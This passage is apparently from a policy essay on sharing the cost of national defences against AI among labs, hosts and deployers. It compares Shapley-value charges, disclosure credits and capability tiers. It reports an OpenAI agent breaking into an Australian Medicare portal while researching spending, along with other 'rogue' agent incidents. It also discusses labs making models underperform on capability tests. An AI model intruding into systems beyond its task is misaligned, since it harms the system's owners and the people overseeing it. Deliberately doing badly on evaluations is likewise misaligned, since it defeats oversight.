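Public reports do not show which row is closest to the truth. According to the labs' statement, their researchers worked separately, but they may have found the same weakness or different ones. Even a list of the weaknesses might not be enough, because two different weaknesses could force the replacement of the same equipment, and then the first row would still apply. The labs are also withholding the exact dates of discovery, so nobody outside them can charge the first finder for the cost of speeding up the replacement and the second for any cost it added.

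A hostile or foreign laboratory might have found the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI note that American labs are not the only ones doing such research. If another laboratory would have published the same findings six months later, the two labs brought forward the rush to replace encryption by only six months, and the amount to share would be the cost of those six months rather than of 30 months.

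Hosts and deployers would probably pay nothing. The labs found the weaknesses with unreleased models, which no host had offered to the public and no deployer had built a product on. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, endorsed the faster switch, but this does not mean they caused it. They also have to pay to replace their own encryption, as do the two labs, which have moved their switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

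The hosts' share of zero depends on leaving ordinary computing services out of the game. If both labs had needed the same cloud company to run their tests, and that company counted as a player, the Shapley value would assign 20 to the company and 5 to each lab. This is the same problem as with the computer maker, and most people would presumably want to exclude the cloud company for the same reason.

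### How a charge could discourage disclosure

The main objection to all of these charges is that they punish the labs for telling the government. A lab that finds a weakness and says nothing adds nothing to the visible bill, although it leaves everyone exposed. Suppose that both labs have found enough to force the hurry and must decide whether to report it:

| What lab 1 does | What lab 2 does | Shapley charge to lab 1 | Leave-one-out charge to lab 1 |
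|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Reports | 15 | 0 |
| Reports | Stays silent | 30 | 30 |
| Stays silent | Reports | 0 | 0 |
| Stays silent | Stays silent | 0 | 0 |

Under the Shapley value, each lab saves money by staying silent, whatever the other does. If both stay silent, the old encryption remains in use until its original replacement date. Leave-one-out is slightly better, because a lab that expects the other to report loses nothing by reporting too. But a lab that reports alone still pays the full 30.

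The charge would also discourage labs from testing whether their models can find weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI defend these tests by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive attempts to break them. A lab could avoid both the charge and the awkwardness of keeping a weakness secret by dropping cryptography from its tests, but its model would be just as capable of finding the weakness for somebody else after release.

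It is uncertain how strong this effect would be. The two labs reported their findings when no such charge existed, so their conduct doesn't show what they would have done under one. A charge would also leave some of their reasons for reporting in place, such as their own reliance on the same encryption. But disclosure may already have consequences for them. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the labs' AI research on cryptography and proposed that the agency see any future findings first. A charge of 15 would add to any such consequences.

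A charge on finders would also conflict with existing policy. The June executive order calls for a rule requiring federal contractors to have procedures for receiving reports of cryptographic vulnerabilities. That rule concerns flaws in contractors' own systems, not new mathematics, but the government would still be inviting reports while charging the people who make them.

### Charging for capability instead of discovery

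One reply is to charge every lab whose models could find such weaknesses, whether or not it has looked. A coalition's cost would then be what the country would need to spend if it knew everything the coalition's models could do. If three labs each had a model that could make faster replacement necessary, each would pay 10. A lab's bill would not depend on whether it looked for weaknesses or reported them.

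This only works if somebody tests every lab's models. Without tests, a lab's report would be the best available evidence that its model is capable, so only the labs that reported would pay. The tests would have to cover unreleased models, since the labs found the weaknesses of 2026 while testing such models. They would also have to specify how much computing power and expert help a model gets, because a model that fails in an hour may succeed in a month.

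Labs would have a financial reason to make their models do badly on such a test, so the testers would need enough access to the models to notice if this happened. They would also need problems whose solutions are not already public. An unpublished weakness in an encryption scheme would make a realistic problem, but every extra person who sees it makes a leak more likely.

If nobody has asked a model about cryptography, it has not yet caused anyone to replace their encryption, so charging its developer would mean charging for risk rather than for a cost that has arisen. That may be fair, since insurers also charge for risk. But the government would have to announce it as a charge for risk, and could not justify it just by pointing to the 30 it had spent.

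### Crediting labs that report

The alternative is to keep the charge for discoveries and give a credit to labs that report them. To remove the penalty for reporting, the credit has to equal the charge, which can be as high as 30 for a lab that reports alone. A lab that gets 10 back on a charge of 15 still pays 5 more than a lab that says nothing.

The government could also penalise labs for concealing discoveries. If a concealed discovery had a one-in-five chance of being found out, the penalty would have to be at least 75 to offset a charge of 15, and 150 to offset a charge of 30. The chance may be lower than that for a mathematical result that only a few employees have seen. To raise it, the government would have to inspect the labs' records or protect employees who speak up.

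A credit needs an authority that can confirm a weakness is real without revealing it to others. It also needs a reporting deadline, because otherwise a lab could keep a discovery for years and report it when the credit was most useful. The authority would also have to decide whether a second lab that reports the same weakness earns as much as the first. If the second earns less, a lab that suspects it is second has less reason to report.

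Some people would go further and pay the labs for finding the weakness. Suppose that, without the labs, there had been a one-in-five chance of an enemy finding it before the planned switch was complete and causing damage of 400, an expected loss of 80. If the faster switch prevents all of that loss at a cost of 30, the country is better off by 50. When the cost function includes expected damage, either lab's report alone lowers the total by 50, so the Shapley value gives each lab a credit of 25 instead of a charge of 15.

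This reverses the result without changing what the labs did, so the decision to count only spending matters more than the choice of sharing rule. Counting avoided damage seems right in principle, because the weakness existed before the labs looked. But the credit depends on a guess about what enemies would have found, and the labs may have affected that. If enemies could have found the weakness only by stealing or copying a lab's model, the lab helped create the danger it is credited with reducing.

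A full credit seems the more practical of the two replies for the discoveries of 2026, because it requires checking the findings that labs report rather than testing every powerful model. But it leaves the 30 unpaid. Unless the government can identify other capable labs to charge, taxpayers and the organisations that own the old equipment will bear the cost of the faster replacement, as they would without any scheme.

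## The information an AI cost-sharing scheme would need

Dividing a whole defence bill would take much more information than crediting labs for the discoveries they report. Officials would have to know who the players are, what defences each model makes necessary, how attackers reach the models and how much people use them. They would also have to estimate what defence would have cost without some of the firms. Nobody had such estimates in 2026, though much of the other information existed, mostly in private hands.

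### The players and the origins of their models

The best public list of AI firms is probably the map that Cen and colleagues described in November 2026. They started with 36 model developers, ran automated searches for news reports, press releases and company blogs, and used a language model to extract the relationships between organisations. They found about 9,700 organisations in more than 13,000 documents. The map can trace chains of relationships that would matter when dividing the cost of defence. For example, one entry lists ByteDance as using OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service.

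Cen and colleagues checked 50 random entries in the map by hand. They confirmed 45 in every detail, could not check the sources of four, and found one established deal that the map listed as a proposal. The documents are a bigger problem than the software that reads them. About 80 percent of the relationships, counted month by month, appear in only one document. Private deals are missing, and companies can exaggerate in press releases. In February 2026, reports of Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI ranged from roughly $20 billion to $100 billion. The searches were in English, so the map probably misses some developers and hosts that work mainly in Chinese.

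The definition of an organisation is also unsettled. Google DeepMind could count as a separate player, as part of Google or as part of Alphabet. A mapmaker can leave that choice to the reader, but a cost-sharing scheme must make it because it can change how much companies owe. In the four-company example, the lab and the deployer together owed 60 as separate companies and 65 as one, so a firm with both businesses would have a reason to put them in separate subsidiaries.

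Whoever runs the scheme must also know which models derive from which. Suppose developer B fine-tunes developer A's open model (trains it further for a narrower purpose). The fine-tuned model requires defences costing 30, although A's model is harmless by itself. Under the Shapley value each developer pays 15, but if B hides where its model came from, B appears to have caused the whole cost and pays 30. If A's model had already required those defences, A would pay 30 and B would pay nothing. But if B then passed its model off as independent work, each would pay 15.

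In both cases B saves 15 by naming its source. Developers would therefore have more reason to claim falsely that their work derives from a rival's than to hide a model's ancestry. A developer might still hide its source if it had trained its model on a lab's outputs against the lab's terms. That would be hard to prove, because different models can produce the same output and, as Hopkins and colleagues point out, nobody can then reliably trace it to a single source.

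The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's voluntary code of practice has a field for the models a new model was derived from. Another field is for evidence of authenticity, such as a secure hash, a short code calculated from a file. A hash can identify an exact copy, but it changes if anyone alters the file.

Most fine-tuned models will never have such a form. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Developers also have until August 2027 to document models on the market before August 2025.

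### The defences each model makes necessary

Developers know most about what their models can do. For the most capable models on the EU market, Annex XI of the AI Act requires them to document evaluation results and any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Article 53 requires developers to give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models, which must keep it confidential.

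Developers that release models under an open licence are exempt unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the strongest open models probably aren't exempt. Many weaker models that criminals may find good enough still are.

A developer's test results also don't show how much a model makes others spend on defence. If a model can find flaws in the software of an old hospital scanner, the hospital might replace the scanner for £500,000 or disconnect it from the network for £5,000. Only the hospital and its security advisers could say which of these the model made necessary, and no public register collects their answers.

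A developer could understate the danger by choosing easy tests, stopping them early, or arguing that a rival's model already had the same ability. The people who pay for defence could inflate the figures. For example, a hospital that wanted a new scanner anyway might describe it as protection against AI.

Hu and colleagues offer a partial remedy for missing tests. They would judge what a firm should have foreseen by what a reasonably informed firm in the same role would have foreseen, so that no firm gains from incomplete records. A cost-sharing scheme could likewise assume that a developer's model has a dangerous ability if comparable models have it and the developer has not tested for it.

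### The route from a model to an attack

Only the attackers know exactly which models they used and in what order. A lab sees the requests to its own model, a host sees who downloads a file, and a deployer sees what its customers do. Reed and colleagues find that knowledge of risks stays within separate companies, most likely because of commercial confidentiality.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using other software, make harm harder to trace. An agent may combine one firm's model with another's tools and with "skills" that strangers have uploaded to a public marketplace. According to Hu and colleagues, people assemble these parts without documenting how they depend on each other, and ordinary logs are too coarse to show which part caused the harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to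 act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

Hu and colleagues propose "explicit provenance", a structured record that an agent system produces at every step, linking each part of the system to the company behind it. They tested part of this idea by training monitors to predict from an agent's first steps whether it would fail at its task. In one test on websites, agents that turned to an outside search engine had an estimated failure risk of 43 percent. Hu and colleagues treat this as a sign that the platform's operator had not enforced limits on where the agent could go.

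The experiment shows that step-by-step records contain useful warnings. It is weaker evidence that the records could be used to bill companies, because the monitors predicted failures but did not measure how much each company contributed to them. The agents were also working on test tasks with complete logs, whereas a criminal who runs an open model on a private computer has no reason to keep a log or hand it over.

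Companies could more easily agree on who should keep which records. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides an AI system into five layers and names exactly one accountable party for each component. In its example, an attacker tricks a customer-service chatbot into revealing personal data. The model's developer is accountable for how susceptible the model is to the trick, the cloud company for keeping customers' systems apart, and the application's developer for checking what goes into the chatbot. The organisation that uses the chatbot is accountable for deciding which data the chatbot can access.

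For each layer, the framework lists evidence such as test reports, audit logs and certificates from outside auditors. The list would help an investigator find the right records, but not calculate each company's share of the cost. Knowing that four companies are each accountable for their own component doesn't show whether the leak required all four failures or whether any two would have been enough. CoSAI leaves liability to laws and contracts.

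The framework also describes how companies would slant this input in their own favor. The developer blames the way others configured the model, the cloud company blames its customer, and the application team blames the model's limitations. Firms may also differ in how hard they look for abuse. A lab that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will seem to be involved in more attacks than one that barely looks.

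### Usage logs and download counts

Labs can record every request that reaches a model on their own computers, but a log is useful only if somebody reads it. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, on 18 June 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI found the breach in mid-August, while reviewing old activity after another incident, and told the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach began.

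Part of the delay was on the government's side. The agency read OpenAI's email on 11 September, informed the national cyber-security authority four days later and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI has said it wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

A defence bill for April to June, calculated at the end of July, would have left this breach out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, called it the latest of several incidents that OpenAI did not know about for months. In October OpenAI disclosed four more, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them. OpenAI presumably had better records on its own agents, which caused these incidents, than on criminals who hide their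 purpose. A scheme would therefore have to reopen old bills as new facts came out.

The EU has required developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this with fines since August 2026. But the risk of lawsuits also gives labs a reason to put as little as possible in writing. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that, after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models, California sued the company on 16 November for developing and testing the models without adequate safeguards.

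Ordinary usage figures are mostly private. *Annex XI* requires developers to document how they distribute a model, but not how many people use or download it. A lab could lower its apparent usage by counting customers instead of requests, since one corporate customer may send millions of requests. It could also delete its logs after a few weeks, before anyone asks for them.

Open models leave even fewer records. Each request to a lab's model goes to the lab's computers, but someone who downloads an open model can run it on their own machine without contacting the releaser or the host again. They can also copy the file, remove its safeguards, rename it and give it to others without leaving any trace that the releaser could find.

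Downloads are a poor measure of use. One download could serve a student for an afternoon or a company with a million customers. An automatic test that fetches the same file every night adds 365 downloads a year, even if nobody ever asks the model a question. A releaser could make its model look less widely used by reporting only downloads from its official page, ignoring copies hosted elsewhere. A host could also change what it counts as a download.

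The Shapley value doesn't always require usage data. If one attacker with a copy of the model is enough to make a hospital replace its software, the cost depends on whether the model is available, not how many people have it. Usage matters for defences whose cost grows with the number of attacks, such as investigating fraud.

### Spending in a world without some of the firms

Nobody can look up what a country would have spent if an open releaser and a host had existed without any frontier lab. The water engineers in Skåne could estimate the cost of systems that nobody built because they knew the price of pipes and pumps. Security officials would instead have to imagine what criminals would have done with different tools and how hospitals, banks and ministries would have responded. Even the switch to new encryption, which had a budget for the original plan, seems to have had no official estimate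 of the extra cost.

Occasionally a developer withdraws a model, which gives officials a partial test of whether it added to the cost of defence. They can watch whether attacks and spending decline. Both may change little even if the model did add to the cost, because the country has already paid for its defences and, if the model was open, copies are still in circulation.

This is also the easiest input to dispute. The lab will argue that computer systems would have needed hardening anyway because of open models, the releaser will argue the same about the lab, and both may be right. Each company could hire experts to support its version, and no measurement would show which was wrong.

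### Schemes that need fewer figures

The four companies in the example can form 15 coalitions, but the example needed only the cost of each of the four defences and a list of the companies that make it necessary. A coalition's cost is the total cost of the defences its members make necessary. For ten companies and twelve defences, officials would need twelve costs and twelve lists instead of 1,023 coalition costs.

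This method assumes that each defence is either necessary or not and has the same price whatever else the country buys. Suppose that policing hosted copies costs 20 with one releaser and 28 with two. Officials would have to add a component costing 8 that is necessary only if the host and both releasers are present. They could represent any cost function by adding enough components, some with negative costs, but with four companies they might need as many as 15. The method saves work only if most possible interactions are too small to matter.

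A scheme based on capability tiers needs even less information, only the added cost of each tier and the tier of each developer's model. It relies on the runway assumption that defences against a more capable model also work against every weaker one. This may not hold, since an open model may need different defences from a closed one.

The EU already sorts AI models into rough tiers by the computing power used to train them. It generally treats a model that can produce text, speech, images or video as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, and presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. Annex XI of the AI Act requires developers to document the computing power they used, so officials could assign tiers from existing paperwork. But two models trained with equal computing power may differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker.

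Tiers based on tests of dangerous abilities would be more accurate, but each developer would have a strong reason to score just below a threshold. The frontier lab in the earlier example would pay 20 instead of 60 if it convinced officials that its model belonged one tier lower. The country would still need the top tier's defences, and nobody would pay the 40 they cost.

A third way to save work is to charge only the largest firms. In Cen and colleagues' data, a tenth of the companies account for about 80 percent of the business ties, so a short list would cover most of the industry. But business ties don't measure danger, and a small group with few partners could release the one open model that makes a defence necessary. Leaving that group off the list would shift its share of the cost to everyone on it.

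### Publishing a range of shares

Officials could publish the shares under each reasonable assumption instead of a single number. In the four-company example, the companies might disagree about what makes the hardening necessary:

| What makes the hardening necessary | Releaser | Host | Lab | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The releaser, or the lab and the deployer together | 30 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
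| Only the releaser, because the others' safeguards stop criminals | 40 | 10 | 35 | 15 |
| The releaser or the lab, because attackers don't need the deployer | 25 | 10 | 50 | 15 |

The cost estimates are uncertain too. In each row, a party's Shapley share is a sum of fixed fractions of the four component costs, so if every component could be up to 20 percent higher or lower, every share could be as well. With both kinds of uncertainty combined, the releaser would owe between 20 and 48, the host between 8 and 12, the lab between 28 and 60, and the deployer between 12 and 24.

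These ranges would show that the host owes much less than the lab or the releaser, but not which of those two owes more. That may be enough to reject equal shares, under which the host would pay 25. But the ranges are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them, and every company would propose assumptions that lower its own minimum.

Someone still has to choose a charge within each company's range. Charging the bottom of the range would be hard to dispute, but it would raise only 68 of the estimated 100 and leave 32 to taxpayers. It would also reward companies for withholding data, since doing so would widen their ranges and lower their bills. A better rule would charge a company near the top of its range if the uncertainty came from its own missing records, and near the bottom if it came from the government's.

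### Truthful reports, full payment and efficiency

Economists have studied how to divide a cost among people who may lie. Moulin and Shenker (2001), in *Strategyproof sharing of submodular costs*, consider users who want a service, such as a connection to a network. Everybody knows what it would cost to serve each group of users, but only each individual user knows what the service is worth to them. Each user reports a value, and a fixed procedure, called a mechanism, determines who gets the service and what each pays.

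A theorem by Green, Kohlberg and Laffont shows that no mechanism can always meet three desirable goals at once: making honesty every user's best choice, covering the cost exactly, and being efficient, which means serving the group with the greatest total value minus cost.

Suppose a service costs 12 however many people use it, and three users value it at 7, 5 and 3. Together they value it at 15, so serving all of them is efficient. A mechanism based on the Shapley value first offers it to each user for 4. The third user refuses, so the price for the other two rises to 6. The second user refuses, and the first will not pay 12 alone. Nobody gets the service, and the users miss a possible gain of 3.

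The users still have no reason to lie. If the third user claimed a value of 4, the service would go ahead, but that user would pay 4 for something worth 3. If the first user claimed less than 4, they could only lose the service or make it more expensive for the others.

An efficient mechanism would serve all three users and let each keep the gain that their presence makes possible. If any one of them left, the service would not be worth buying, so each keeps a gain of 3. They pay 4, 2 and 0, which covers only half the cost. Users can also easily cheat together. If the first two both claimed a value of 12, nobody would pay anything.

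In *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, an earlier version of the article, Moulin and Shenker (1996) therefore prefer mechanisms that cover the cost. They look for ones that no group can manipulate by lying together. They also require that nobody receives money or pays more than they say the service is worth to them, and that anyone who offers enough can get it. Among these mechanisms, the one based on the Shapley value has the smallest worst-case loss.

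Under the Shapley value, the worst case in the example is three users who value the service at just under 12, 6 and 4. They all go without it and together lose almost 10. Another rule offers the service to one user at a time for the full 12 and, once somebody accepts, gives it to the rest for free. Under that rule, three users with values just under 12 would all refuse and together lose almost 24. This argument for the Shapley value is based on incentives, not fairness.

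Cost sharing designed for network users doesn't carry over well to a defence bill. A user who pretends not to want a connection may lose it, which discourages lying. A lab that pretends its model is harmless pays less and loses nothing, because the country has to defend itself anyway. Network users can also decline the service and pay nothing, which a compulsory charge is meant to stop firms from doing.

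Moulin and Shenker assume that the costs are known and the values are private, but an AI firm has private knowledge of the cost itself. Their theorem also requires concave costs. Capability tiers meet this condition, but the four-company example does not, because the deployer adds nothing to the cost by itself but adds 60 when the lab is present.

A government could discourage labs from understating their tier by making any lab that claims a lower tier fully liable for attacks that the lower tier's defences fail to stop. Suppose the lower tier saves a lab 40 a year, and there is a one-in-ten chance each year of such an attack, with damage of 500. The expected liability is then 50 a year, so the lab does better to be honest. This works only if investigators can trace the attack to the lab's model and the lab can pay. It would do little to deter an open releaser that has no money.

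The original result would suit a service that AI companies want, such as a shared team that warns its members about stolen accounts. Each member could report what the warnings are worth to it, and a member that understated that value would risk losing access.

### Who could do the calculation

The companies can't run the scheme themselves, because each would have to show its test results and customer numbers to competitors. The EU's AI Office can already request technical documents and must keep them confidential. But those documents don't include usage figures or the cost of defence, so the office would need new powers to collect that information.

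A government that ran the scheme would have a conflict of interest, because it pays part of the defence bill and gains whenever companies pay more. Its security agencies would also be reluctant to tell outsiders which public systems are weak, so companies could hardly check the charges for protecting those systems.

An independent body would be more credible. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an independent registry that connects every AI agent to a legally responsible person or company, and argues that organisations should deal only with registered agents. Such a registry could supply much of the list of players, but little information about routes of misuse, because criminals would not register their agents.

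Even the final bills could reveal secrets. In the capability example, the four developers paid 5, 15, 20 and 60. If the body published these bills and the cost of each tier, anybody could work out that one developer was alone in the top tier, which that developer might want to hide from its rivals. Sending each developer only its own bill would protect the secret, but then no developer could check that the others had paid their share.

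A workable compromise might be to publish the method, the component costs and a range for each type of company, and let outside auditors see the rest. The auditors would confirm that the inputs match the companies' records and that the bills add up, without disclosing the records. Cloud companies already use outside auditors to certify their security, and CoSAI lists such certificates among its evidence. A firm that disputed its bill could ask a tribunal to review the figures in private. Neither auditors nor a tribunal could verify what the country would have spent without that firm, so the body would have to publish its reasoning on that point so that anyone could challenge it.
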